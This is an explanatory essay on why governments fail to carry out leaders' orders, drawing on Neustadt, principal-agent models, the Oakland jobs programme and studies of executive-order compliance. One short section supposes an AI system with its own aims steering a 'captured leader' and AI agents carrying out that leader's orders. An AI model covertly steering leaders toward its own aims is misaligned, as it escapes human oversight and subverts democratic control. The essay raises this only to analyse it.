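# Bureaucratic resistance and the gap between leaders' orders and what governments do

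## Why governments do not simply carry out orders

Bureaucratic resistance occurs when officials delay, weaken, ignore or refuse a leader's orders that they are supposed to carry out. It is one cause of the implementation gap, which is the difference between what a leader ordered and what the government did. Officials also fall short because they lack the staff, money or information to do what the leader wants, and occasionally they do more than anyone asked. Friction is the general word for anything that slows, changes or stops the execution of an order, whether or not anybody intends it.

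The best-known remark on the subject is Harry Truman's. Before the 1952 election, he used to predict that Dwight Eisenhower, the general who was about to win it, would sit at the president's desk and say "Do this! Do that!", "And nothing will happen." Truman said the job would be nothing like the Army, and poor Ike would find it very frustrating. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked for Truman, told the story in *Presidential Power* (1960), which Mayer (2001), in *With the Stroke of a Pen*, calls "the single most influential statement about the office" in fifty years. According to Neustadt, by 1958 an Eisenhower aide was reporting much what Truman had foreseen. The president still felt that his decisions should settle matters, and he reacted with "shocked surprise" when they came back undone or done wrong.

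Neustadt concluded that a president's formal powers "are no guarantee of power", and that his real power is the power to persuade. In his reading, the framers of the American constitution set up separate institutions that share powers, rather than separating the powers themselves, as is commonly said. Congress gives departments their legal authority and money, so a department head who gets an instruction from the White House also has to keep Congress happy.

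Neustadt accepted that a bare order sometimes works, and he called such an order self-executing. Mayer and a set of reading notes, *Richard Neustadt, Presidential Power* (2010), together list his five conditions for one. The president must be plainly involved, the wording must be clear, and the order must be public. The people who receive it must control whatever they need to carry it out, and they must see no reason to doubt his authority. Neustadt's three examples were Truman's firing of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Eisenhower's use of troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock in 1957. All three orders took effect, but none got the president what he ultimately wanted. The seizure of the mills, for instance, only delayed a strike and a settlement that broke Truman's price controls.

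Mayer points out that in the steel case, owners and workers at first went along with Truman's seizure of the mills on his word, even though the Supreme Court later ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The order worked because people believed it was lawful.

Mayer thinks Neustadt made command look weaker than it is. Statutes do not carry themselves out either, yet nobody concludes from this that they are unimportant. Many presidential requests meet "routine compliance", without bargaining or a showdown. When Congress would not approve $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico in 1995, Bill Clinton authorised $20 billion from an existing fund on his own authority, and the commitment stood. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) goes further and argues that presidents often get their way by acting first and alone, which leaves Congress and the courts to undo what they have done. But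 this argument is mostly about whether a president can make policy without the other branches, rather than whether departments then carry it out. Howell concedes that subordinates can obstruct a president, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did when Clinton threatened to lift the ban on gay people in the military.

Neustadt also underestimated how good Eisenhower was at the job. Greenstein (2010), in *Standing Neustadt on His Head*, used private papers that scholars could first read in the 1970s and found that Eisenhower was a shrewd operator who concealed his role. In March 1954, for example, Eisenhower wanted to bring Lyndon Johnson, the Senate's Democratic leader, into line, so he telephoned his Treasury secretary and asked him to speak to a Texas oilman who backed Johnson. This improves Eisenhower's reputation, but it also tends to support Neustadt's main point, because Eisenhower was not relying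 on orders. Truman may also have been wrong about the Army. Jonathan Bernstein writes in Bloomberg View's *The 1960 Book That Explains Why Trump Is a Failure* (2017) that getting things done there is "a lot more complicated" than Neustadt understood.

### The principal-agent problem

Neustadt's explanation depends on the American constitution. The principal-agent problem is a more general explanation, which also applies to a dictatorship or a post office. It arises when one person, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who has his own aims and information. Stephenson and Gersen (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, find the problem between the president and cabinet secretaries and between "virtually any supervisor and subordinate". A long chain of command therefore contains the problem many times, because everyone in the middle is an agent to the person above and a principal to the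 person below.

Take an invented case. A minister orders her inspectors to visit every factory in the country once a year.

Her inspectors may not want what she wants. Some would rather visit fewer factories and inspect them properly, while others would rather go home early. They also know things she does not, such as which factories are dangerous and how long a decent inspection takes, so when they tell her the target is impossible, she cannot easily tell whether they are right. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, builds his models on this problem of hidden information. In them, the best decision for the principal depends on facts that only the agents hold, and the agents would like those facts to be used differently.

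Another problem is hidden action. The minister sees the completed forms but not the visits. Economists call the resulting temptation to shirk moral hazard, and it exists because watching the agent is "infeasible or expensive", as Magazinnik (2020) writes in the lecture notes *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The minister could send a second inspector to check on the first, but that would double the payroll, and the second inspector would face the same temptation. Her own attention is even scarcer. She can look into only a tiny share of what her ministry does in a day, and checking factories takes time from her other work.

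She cannot solve this by taking away all her inspectors' discretion, meaning their room to decide how, when or whether to act. She needs them to have some because they have the training and are on the spot. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) adds that some agencies work under mandates so vague that there is "in effect no principal in the first place". Such an agency can behave badly, but it is hard to say which order it is failing to carry out.

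For a long time, scholars had much more theory than evidence about how bureaucrats behave. In 1997 the organisation theorist James March observed that they knew more about abstract agents than about real bureaucrats, a remark Golden (2000) uses to open *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, her study of the Reagan years. Also in 1997, the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates published a book that tried to address this. They distinguished three ways an official can respond to an order. He can work, by putting effort into the policy; shirk, by holding effort back out of laziness or dislike of the policy; or sabotage it, by putting effort into making it fail.

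In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates used surveys, observational studies and administrative records to study federal employees, social workers and police officers. They found that officials mostly work hard because of the kind of job they signed up for and the influence of their colleagues and the members of the public they deal with. Supervisors' power to punish them explains little of this effort. The finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest principal-agent models, in which an unwatched agent does as little as possible.

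People who apply to an environmental agency tend to care about the environment. That commitment keeps them working when no one is checking, but it also gives them a reason to stall when a new leader tells them to stop enforcing the rules, so the finding does not mean that officials will obey every order.

### When resistance pays

A small model helps with the orders that officials do not want to carry out. It borrows from the economics of crime, and specifically from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker's would-be offender weighs what he stands to gain against the chance of getting caught times the severity of the punishment. For an official, let c be the personal cost of obeying, which might be extra work, a damaged career or a bad conscience. Let p be the chance that a superior detects resistance, and F the penalty if that happens. The official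 resists when

c > p × F

Suppose an official loses c = 10 by obeying an order and faces a penalty of F = 100 if caught resisting. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.05, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than 10, so the official resists. If p is 0.2, the expected penalty is 20, so the official obeys. The official switches from resisting to obeying at p = c/F, which here is 0.1.

The model also suggests why open defiance should be rarer than quiet resistance. An official who refuses to his superior's face makes p equal to 1, so with F at 100, he will refuse only if c is above 100. If he instead delays the order without refusing it, p might be 0.05, and c only has to be above 5.

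A leader can change this calculation in several ways. She can pick people who already agree with her, which lowers c. This is the point of using political appointees, whom the current leader chooses, rather than career officials, who serve one government after another. She can also raise p by watching more closely, or raise F, though career officials often have job protections that limit how far. In theory, a penalty of 400 with a 0.05 chance of detection deters as well as a penalty of 100 with a 0.2 chance. *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015), from the University of Michigan Population Studies Center, summarises Becker as concluding that rare, severe punishments are the cheaper deterrent. The evidence against his theory concerns prison sentences, so it may not apply to officials. Within a government, heavy penalties probably also encourage false reports, because an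 official who cannot meet an order and faces ruin for failing has a strong reason to say he has met it.

This is compatible with Brehm and Gates's findings. If most officials want to do their jobs, then c is zero or below for most orders, and officials obey even when p is zero. The calculation matters for the minority of orders that go against an official's interests or her idea of what the job is for.

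There is some direct evidence that p matters too. In 2013 the New York Police Department suddenly required officers who stopped a suspect to write their superiors a full account of the reasons. A study of millions of these records found officers "highly responsive" to the scrutiny, according to Princeton University's *Police Officers Highly Motivated by Supervisor Scrutiny* (2017). This finding concerns close supervision of one recorded act, which is narrower than how hard people work in general, so it need not contradict Brehm and Gates, who also studied police. In a later book, *Teaching, Tasks, and Trust*, Brehm and Gates give supervisors a large role, mainly in training and supporting their staff.

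### Six ways an order and its result part

"The bureaucracy ignored the order" can describe very different events. It helps to separate six of them.

1. Refusal: the official says no, or resigns rather than act.
2. Delay: the official acts late, or so late that it no longer matters.
3. Distortion: the official does something, but it differs from what the leader meant.
4. False reporting: the official tells the leader that the thing is done when it is not.
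5. Incapacity: the official tries, and lacks the people, money, information or reach to succeed.
6. Over-compliance: the official does more than the order required, in the direction he thinks the leader wants.

Refusal and false reporting are always deliberate, but incapacity never is, at least for the official assigned the job. Over-compliance is deliberate but is not resistance, since the official is trying to please the leader or protect himself.

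Delay and distortion can result from deliberate resistance or from ordinary procedure, which causes most of the difficulty in judging real cases. A programme may be late because someone is covertly working against it, which is part of what the scholar Rosemary O'Leary calls guerrilla government. It may also be late because it needs dozens of clearances, or separate approvals, from people who all support it. The two look the same from the leader's office. American intelligence officers understood this in 1944, when the Office of Strategic Services published a sabotage manual for occupied Europe. Canadian Government Executive's *Simple Sabotage* reprints the manual's advice to insist on doing everything through channels and never permit short-cuts, which would make a saboteur look just like a conscientious clerk.

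Officials commonly distort orders without any ill will when leaders reward the one thing they can count. Reeves (2024), in *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior*, studied highway patrol troopers who faced targets for traffic enforcement. The targets made troopers put in more effort, but they also lowered the quality of enforcement and delayed the troopers' other duties. The troopers were not defying an order, and a superior who looked only at the enforcement figures would have thought the targets a success.

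Several of these problems can affect the same order. For example, an office with no staff fails to build a clinic, then tells its superiors that the clinic is open. It is still important to distinguish the problems because they have different remedies. Closer monitoring may catch the lie, but the office will still need staff to build the clinic.

### What this has to do with AI

Suppose an AI system with aims of its own came to steer the decisions of a president or prime minister (a "captured leader"), perhaps because the leader had learned to trust its advice over everyone else's. Government departments would still have to carry out the leader's orders, and some of their staff would stall, misunderstand, refuse or be unable to comply. How much would that reduce the AI's influence?

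AI could also take over the departments. Some governments now plan to hand official work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. An AI agent with no aims of its own and a log of its every step would have a c of about zero and a p close to 1. Under the model above, it would obey whoever was in charge, including a captured leader. It is unclear whether real AI agents would be like that.

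Foot-dragging by officials can slow a captured leader, but it also slows one who won a fair election and is trying to do what the voters chose, which weakens the case for keeping plenty of friction in government. Wirsching (2023) argues that officials with strong unions and secure jobs can cut their effort together to put pressure on elected politicians, and examines the idea with data on New York police response times to emergency calls and on what city council members wanted. Where officials do this, the public waits longer for help, even though friction is supposed to protect them.

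## The Oakland jobs programme and the arithmetic of many approvals

A government programme can achieve very little even when almost nobody opposes it. The standard example is a jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1965 Congress authorised subsidies for public works that would create jobs for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Department of Commerce, ran the scheme and focused on Oakland. In 1966 it announced with some fanfare that about $23 million in federal money would bring the city 3,000 jobs.

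Much of the plan depended on an aircraft maintenance hangar, which the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, would build with EDA money and lease to World Airways, a private airline. In return, World would hire unemployed local people, first to build the hangar and later to service aircraft in it. Few of them knew how to service aircraft, so somebody would also have to train them.

By the end of 1971 the EDA had spent roughly $10 million and created fewer than 100 jobs. Only a small fraction of those went to the long-term unemployed. The plan had allowed about $7,700 for each job, but each one cost more than $100,000.

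In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) pieced together what had gone wrong. Its long subtitle includes "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". Both were political scientists at Berkeley, next door to Oakland, and according to *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, their book was the second of at least six volumes by a research team that worked in partnership with the city. O'Toole (2011) notes in *The EDA in Oakland* that most serious research on how governments carry out policy has cited the book since. He is less impressed by its claim to have started the subject from nothing, since Pressman and Wildavsky had ignored almost all existing work in public administration.

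### How the hangar got stuck

The EDA wanted the right to take its money back if World did not hire the people it was supposed to hire. World refused, and after long negotiations it agreed only to put a hiring plan in the contract.

In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected, and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA delayed its answer while it sought firmer hiring promises from World, and nobody built anything in the meantime. In early 1969 the EDA refused. Early that year World also withdrew its hiring plan and offered another that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The EDA's only real hold over World was the money, but withholding it also delayed the hangar that the jobs depended on.

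The training scheme did worse. It needed approval from World, the EDA, California's employment department, and units inside the federal Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). Reviews and negotiations went on for nearly two years until HEW vetoed the scheme in 1968, after which World stopped taking part. Nobody signed contracts for the architects' plans for the hangar until mid-1971, five years after the EDA had promised the jobs.

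None of these participants objected to jobs for the unemployed. Pressman and Wildavsky listed reasons why people who share a goal might still hold it up. HEW was already supporting another training centre in the area and saw the new scheme as a competitor for the same scarce funds. Many EDA employees thought their agency existed to help small towns and the countryside, and saw a big city as a distraction. The Port's engineering staff had other projects to finish. Some participants disagreed about who should be in charge or which legal procedure applied, and others were keen but had no power to help.

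O'Toole quotes the book's verdict that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". This describes the Port's busy engineers well, but it is less convincing for World, which wanted a hangar with as few obligations as possible. The EDA was paying for the hangar in order to secure those obligations. This conflict was a principal-agent problem and would have existed even with far less paperwork.

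### Thirty decision points and seventy clearances

To show how small hesitations add up, Pressman and Wildavsky counted the agreements the programme needed. They defined a decision point as a stage where participants had to agree before work could continue, and counted one clearance for each participant whose consent was needed there. They found 30 decision points and 70 clearances.

Let p be the chance that a participant gives a clearance. (This is a different p from the chance of getting caught in the model of resistance above.) If the programme needs all 70 clearances, and each participant decides independently of the others, then

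P(success) = p^70

At p = 0.9, the chance of getting all 70 clearances is about 0.0006, or one in 1,600. At 0.95 it is about 0.03, and at 0.99 it is about 0.49. So even if every participant is 99% likely to agree, the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. At p = 0.9, the chance of success falls below one half after only seven clearances.

The book's printed table is very close to these figures for 0.9 and 0.99, but for 0.95 it has 0.00395, about a seventh of the correct value. The mistake makes the programme's chance of success look smaller than the model implies, although the correct figure is still only about 3%.

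The authors also estimated how much delay the clearances would cause if everyone did eventually agree. They took one week as a minimal delay, three weeks as a moderate one and six weeks as the maximum. If a third of the 70 clearances fall into each group, the total is

(70 ÷ 3) × (1 + 3 + 6) = 233⅓ weeks

This is about four and a half years, close to what happened in Oakland. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because the authors chose the weeks when they already knew how long the programme had taken. O'Toole makes a similar complaint about the whole book. He thinks the authors fitted the theory to the story afterwards.

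The estimate also assumes that participants consider the programme one after another. If everyone at a given decision point had considered it at the same time, 30 decision points at the full six weeks each would have taken 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. The estimate also spreads the delay over 70 short waits, whereas in Oakland a few long disputes caused much of it. The training scheme alone took up nearly two years, and the Port's request for more money lasted from 1968 into 1969.

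### What happens if you ask again

Many federal programmes survive, though hardly any would if the multiplication were right. Elinor Bowen addressed this paradox in a 1982 article, keeping the probability theory but dropping the assumption that each participant gets one independent vote and that a single "no" is final. Her article is much more optimistic about programmes than the book and recommends four tactics: persistence, packaging clearances together, building a bandwagon, and cutting the policy down.

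Persistence makes the biggest difference. Suppose a participant has a 0.9 chance of approving a request, and a refusal only means that the applicant has to come back. The chance of two refusals in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of getting approval within two tries is 0.99. With k tries for each clearance, the chance for the whole programme is

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^70

If each try at a clearance has a 0.9 chance of success, allowing two tries per clearance raises the programme's chance of success from 0.0006 to about 0.49. A third try raises the chance of getting each clearance to 0.999 and the whole programme's chance to about 0.93.

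| Chance of approval at each try | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

If each request has a 90% chance of approval, a programme that keeps asking until it has all 70 clearances should expect about eight refusals along the way. At six weeks per refusal, that adds roughly 11 months. Bowen's version, in which programmes mostly arrive late, seems a more realistic picture of government than the original model, in which they almost always fail.

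Packaging works because it reduces the number of separate decisions. If an agency can get participants to treat the 70 clearances as ten packages of seven, and each package has a 90% chance of approval, the programme has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of clearing all ten on a single try. A package may be harder to pass than a single item because it contains more to dislike. But even if each package has only an 80% chance, the programme has about an 11% chance of getting through, compared with 0.06% for 70 separate clearances at 90% each.

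Cutting a policy down also reduces the number of approvals it needs, but it can defeat the policy's purpose. The training scheme in Oakland needed at least five approvals. If each approval had a 90% chance, dropping the scheme would have raised the programme's chance of full approval by about 70%. It would also have left World Airways with a hangar full of skilled jobs that very few unemployed people could do. A programme cut down in this way can look like a success on paper, because the building is finished and the money is spent, while the implementation gap is as wide as before.

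### What independence assumes

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that learning that the first 69 participants all said yes should make you no more confident that the last one will. This is implausible, because people look at what others have done and are reluctant to block a project everyone else has approved. They are also often responding to the same things, such as whether the president cares about the programme or whether any money is left.

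In an extreme case, ten programmes need 70 clearances each. Nine are popular and every participant approves them, while the tenth is so bad that every participant rejects it. Each participant has approved 90% of the programmes, so p is 0.9, as before, but 90% of the programmes get through rather than 0.06%. Real governments are somewhere between these two extremes, and the original model puts them all at the 0.06% end.

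Bowen's bandwagon is one way to raise the chance of success. Suppose the first participant has a 0.9 chance of approving, and each yes makes the next participant more comfortable, so that everyone after the first has a 0.995 chance. The programme then succeeds about 64% of the time on a single try, even though it still needs all 70 clearances. It therefore makes sense to begin with a participant whose approval will impress the others.

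Participants can also make each other less likely to agree. After HEW vetoed the training scheme, World gave up on it. The EDA had publicly promised Oakland 3,000 jobs before settling terms with World, which probably made it easier for World to hold out for better terms. An agency that has already collected 69 approvals may be in a weak position with the seventieth participant, who knows how badly it needs his approval.

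The retry calculation also assumes independence, since it gives a second request the same odds as the first, regardless of why the first failed. This is reasonable if a form was incomplete or somebody was on holiday, but much less so if the official has a settled objection, because he will still have it next month. HEW did not want a rival for its training money, and asking again would not have changed that.

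Persistence helps much less if even a few refusals are permanent. Suppose each clearance has a 90% chance of approval on the first request (p = 0.9), and one refusal in ten is permanent. Each clearance then has a 1% chance of being permanently refused. Even an agency that could keep asking indefinitely would get all 70 clearances only about 49% of the time (0.99^70). If it needed only 20, it would succeed about 82% of the time.

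### Alexander's objections

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and was harsher than Bowen. He concluded that its supposed proof depends on its assumptions and calculations, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy.

The objection about the probabilities seems to me the most damaging one to the book's numbers. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the programme almost 800 times more likely to succeed. Either value could be described as "people mostly agree", and nobody had measured which was closer to the truth in Oakland or anywhere else. It is easier to ignore the individual clearances and count how many orders a government carries out, as researchers have since done for American presidents' executive orders.

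Oakland was a special case, which also helps to explain why so many programmes survive. The EDA was trying to build something new out of organisations that did not normally work together and did not answer to it. Most of what governments do is already established, so a pension office that paid people last month does not need 70 new approvals to pay them again this month.

Alexander adds that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on each other. This is nearly the opposite of the book's lesson that every additional participant adds a chance of failure. But it is plausible, because two departments that will need each other's help next year have a reason to be accommodating now. World had little such reason. It was a private company dealing with a federal agency over one building, and it apparently threatened to walk away at least once.

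### Persistence, fewer hands and goodwill

The number of clearances is still a serious problem in the corrected model, which also gives some idea of what a leader should do about it. In the original case, 70 independent clearances at p = 0.9 give the programme a 0.0006 chance of success. If the leader makes one reluctant participant's approval certain, the chance rises to 0.0007. If she instead finds a way to do without half of the clearances, it rises to about 0.025, 40 times the original figure. If she keeps all 70 but has staff who will go back once after every refusal, it rises to 0.49. Halving the clearances and going back after refusals raises it to about 0.70.

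A leader who wants a programme to happen should therefore worry less about any one participant's enthusiasm and more about how many people have to sign and whether somebody will still be chasing the signatures in two years. The exception is a participant who will never agree. If his consent is necessary, the programme has no chance of success, however willing the other 69 are. Once HEW had decided against the training scheme, the EDA needed one that HEW did not have to approve.

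## How often American executive orders are carried out

An executive order is a written instruction from the American president to officials in the executive branch. Truman used one to desegregate the armed forces. Each order has a number, cites the legal authority behind it and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. An order has the force of law but cannot contradict a statute, and a president can easily revoke it.

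Executive orders are numbered and published, but checking whether they are carried out is very hard because agencies do much of their work out of sight. The Intercept's *Trump Assigned Himself an Awful Lot of Homework That Isn't Getting Done* (2017) found that agencies had not made public a single one of the reports Donald Trump had ordered them to send him, even when they said they had delivered them. Orders also ask for such different things, from setting up a committee to closing a prison, that no single test fits them all. Even a full check of the published orders would leave out what presidents tell their aides in person, which nobody can list. According to a review from the Cato Institute, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige admits in the last chapter of his book on how presidents produce executive orders that "we don't know" whether agencies then do what the president expected.

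### What the 2.5 percent counts

Kennedy (2014), in *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen*, made one of the first attempts to measure this, and took his title from Truman's prediction about Eisenhower. He traced what ten agencies did about executive orders, using data from 1989 to 2011. An agency had responded if it published a final rule (a finished regulation) that cited the order as part of its authority. In a summary of the study, Kennedy gives these probabilities:

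| The order | Chance of a final rule in response |
|---|---|
| Baseline for any single order | just under 2.5% |
| Names the agency | about 8.5% |
| Asks for a rule | about 35% |
| Names the agency and asks for a rule | over 67% |

The introduction to that summary gives an average order only a 2.5% chance of "being implemented". But many orders need no regulation. Kennedy's own example is the temporary advisory committee, which can start meeting without any rule, yet the study counts its order as having had no response. Many orders also have nothing to do with most of the ten agencies. The study therefore does not show that officials ignore 97% of what presidents order.

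As a hypothetical example of this distortion, suppose presidents issue 1,000 orders, only 40 of them need a rule, and agencies write 25 of those rules. The measured response would be 2.5%, even though agencies wrote 62.5% of the required rules. They may have carried out all of the other 960 orders or none of them.

The measure can also overstate how often orders are carried out. It counts a rule even if the rule comes years late, weakens what the president wanted, or is one the agency would have written anyway.

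The 67% figure is more informative, because it covers cases where the president told a particular agency to write a rule. In about a third of these cases, no rule citing the order appeared. Part of the increase from 2.5% results from the method, since an order that asks for a rule is more likely to produce one. But the effect of naming the agency fits Neustadt's view that a self-executing order needs clear wording.

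Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their head disagreed with the president's politics. Two popular explanations for why agencies do not respond were not supported. Sprawling agencies were no less responsive than compact ones, and conservative agencies responded to liberal presidents about as well as to conservative ones.

Agencies also responded less when political appointees made up a larger share of their staff. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a leader can secure obedience by appointing loyalists. Kennedy speculates that such agencies may be less competent, but he did not test this. Later work makes it more plausible. Bednar (2025) uses a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings to argue that presidents fail to carry out their agendas because agencies lack the capacity. According to The Regulatory Review's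 *Week in Review* (2025), he found that presidents often struggled at weaker agencies whether or not they had much control. He also thinks tight presidential control can make it harder to hire experts. A leader who fills an agency with loyalists may therefore lower c, the burden on officials of obeying, but lose some of the people who knew how to do the work.

### Orders that agencies write themselves

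In a later study, *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) examined 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004, again treating a final rule as the sign of a response. Agencies were more likely to respond when the order was specific and when they had the capacity to comply, and less likely when they had enough influence to get away with not complying.

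The study also examined whether agencies were less responsive to orders that the White House wrote without their involvement. Exclusion made little difference on its own, but agencies with more structural insulation from the president were less responsive than others to orders they had no part in drafting. In those years, an insulated agency might be a commission whose members the president could not simply dismiss.

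This is roughly what one would expect if officials resist when c exceeds the expected penalty, p × F. Suppose leaving an agency out of the drafting raises c from 2 to 8 because the resulting order fits its work badly. If p × F is 10, the agency obeys either way. If insulation has cut p × F to 5, the agency obeys only if it helped write the order.

Officials who resist orders usually face some penalty even if they aren't dismissed. In an interview for *The Limits of Presidential Influence* (Kennedy 2017), Lynn Scarlett, a deputy secretary of the interior under George W. Bush, recalled that the department moved one particularly obstinate senior career official to a much less desirable location.

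Agencies often help draft executive orders. Rudalevige examined a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 to 2004, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. He found that agencies outside the president's office had written about 44 to 49% of orders almost entirely. The White House budget office also circulates drafts around the government for comment, and some never reach the president.

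An overall success rate is hard to interpret when departments write some of the orders themselves. A president overcomes little resistance when a department carries out an order it wrote to do what it already wanted. If agencies wrote 46% of orders and carried out 95% of those, but only half of the rest, the overall rate would be 71%. A president who wants something the departments do not want should expect 50% or less, since some of the orders they most dislike will have been dropped during drafting. The 50% figure is also a better guide to how often a captured leader's orders would be carried out, if the outside influence wanted things that no department had asked for.

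The real difference may be smaller than in this example. If agencies were much more willing to carry out orders they drafted, Kennedy and Rudalevige should have found that exclusion from drafting had a clear effect at all agencies, but they found it mainly at insulated ones. However, their study covers only responses that took the form of a rule.

### Checking orders line by line

Another approach is to split an order into its separate instructions and look for evidence that someone carried out each one. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, did this for two orders on AI that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020, and for a 2020 act of Congress on the same subject. In late 2022 they searched public records for signs of 45 requirements. They found that the government had implemented 27% and had failed to implement 16%. They could not tell what had happened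 to the other 58%. (The headings in the paper's summary table swap the first two figures, but the text has them the right way round.)

Judging from the percentages, the two executive orders contained 39 of the requirements. Agencies had verifiably met 11 of these and failed to meet three, and the outcome of the other 25 was unknown. The true success rate for the orders was therefore between 28% and 92%. Agencies missed all four deadlines that Congress set in its act.

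The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought it covered had published one. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, which formally met the requirement. The health department listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

The 2020 order told agencies to publish lists of how they used AI, and 168 of 220 had no list. Some of these may have used no AI, so the researchers looked separately at 49 agencies known to use it, and 23 of them had not published a list either.

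Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Nobody had said which agencies had to publish plans, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. The budget office's guidance on what the plans should contain came out about 16 months late. Customs and Border Protection left its facial recognition system off its department's list while running a public website about it, so the omission looks more like confusion than secrecy. Trump signed the 2020 order a month after losing the election, and the researchers do not rule out that agencies were waiting for the president to change.

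Joe Biden's order on AI, signed in October 2023, did much better. It contained 150 requirements, which the same Stanford group tracked publicly. After 90 days, the group could confirm only 11 of the 21 completions that the White House claimed, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. After 180 days, the White House said that agencies had completed everything due by then. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed this for 49 of the 69 requirements, or 71%. Another 11 were in progress, and the trackers found no conclusive evidence for the remaining nine.

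A later audit, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), found that 86% of large agencies had published either the compliance plans that Biden's budget office required or a statement that they did not use AI. The figure for Trump's AI plans was 12%. The two groups of agencies differ, and large agencies find paperwork easier, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement under Biden, but the improvement is still very large.

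Close attention probably explains much of it, since the White House kept publishing progress reports and outsiders were checking them. Several departments had also posted their missing lists of AI uses soon after the first Stanford audit came out. But publishing a plan is an easy way to comply. Of the newly announced chief AI officers, 89% already had another job, and 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

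### The order to close Guantánamo

On his second day in office, in January 2009, Barack Obama ordered the closure of the military prison at Guantánamo Bay "no later than 1 year from the date of the order". The prison then held 240 detainees, according to JURIST's *Guantanamo* (2016). When he left office eight years later, it was still open and held 41, according to Courthouse News' *41 Remain at Gitmo as Trump Era Dawns*. The order failed if success means closing the prison, although the number of detainees had fallen by 83% seven years after the deadline. Kennedy's measure would miss this order because closing a prison does not require a regulation.

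The White House did not immediately put anyone in charge of closing the Guantánamo Bay prison. Greg Craig, the White House counsel who drafted the order, recalls in *'We Should Have Pushed Harder'* that his colleagues expected it to happen "in the ordinary course of business". As a result, nobody was watching Congress for signs of trouble.

By the summer of 2009, Congress required 15 days' notice and a risk assessment before the Pentagon could spend money on moving a Guantanamo detainee. Because of this rule, the government held one man for three more weeks after concluding that he was no longer detainable. Congress effectively blocked transfers in 2010 and did not loosen the rules until 2013, according to PBS's *Why's It Taking So Long to Close Guantanamo?*.

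The Pentagon seems to have added delays of its own. In December 2015, Reuters' *Pentagon Thwarts Obama's Effort to Close Guantanamo* reported that defence officials had been putting up bureaucratic obstacles since 2009. James Dobbins, a State Department envoy, compared negotiating with them to "punching a pillow". They would come to a meeting and make no counter-argument, he said, "And then nothing would happen", which is almost exactly how Truman had put it. Officials also told Reuters that the Pentagon had withheld the full medical records of a detainee whom the government had cleared for release five years earlier. Democracy Now! (2015) noted that Pentagon delays kept four Afghans in the prison for an extra four years after officials had approved their transfer.

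The Pentagon and the White House denied any discord between them. In a reply titled *A Defense Against Accusations of Heroism*, Lietzau (2016), one of the former officials Reuters had named, objected to being cast as disloyal. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because honest worry about a dangerous detainee also leads to more paperwork.

Congress was the main reason the Guantanamo prison stayed open, although stalling at the Pentagon kept some detainees there for years longer. George W. Bush's administration faced no political opposition to transfers and moved 532 detainees out in six years, or about 89 a year. Obama's moved 131 in seven years, or about 19 a year, according to figures that Common Dreams (2015) took from Reuters. Some of the gap may exist because the easiest cases left first. WHYY's *Bid to shut Guantanamo roils Pentagon, White House, Congress* reported that White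 House officials later complained that the defence secretary, Ash Carter, was approving too few transfers when 52 detainees were eligible. But even if Carter had approved all 52 at once, dozens of others would have remained, and Obama needed Congress's help to move them to prisons in the United States.

### The orders of 2025 and 2026

Trump signed 217 executive orders in about the first ten months of his second term, nearly as many as the 220 he signed in his whole first term. There does not seem to be a public count of how many of these orders agencies have carried out, or one that separates orders that courts blocked from orders that agencies neglected.

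A court block is weak evidence of whether officials are willing to obey, because an official who stops work when a judge tells her to is not resisting the president. Agencies may even have been quick to carry out the orders that were blocked, since people are more likely to sue once an order has started to hurt them and have little reason to sue over one that no department acts on.

Some evidence suggests that agencies neglect orders. In October 2025 the White House budget office complained that agencies were not "fully maximizing their energy" in following Trump's orders on regulation, one of which told them to repeal ten rules for every new one. *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that the office had issued new guidance to speed them up. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Three of the steps it required were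 due on 11 March 2026, but more than a month later agencies had not completed or announced any of them, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026). One of these steps was guidance from the Federal Trade Commission on when consumer protection law could override state laws.

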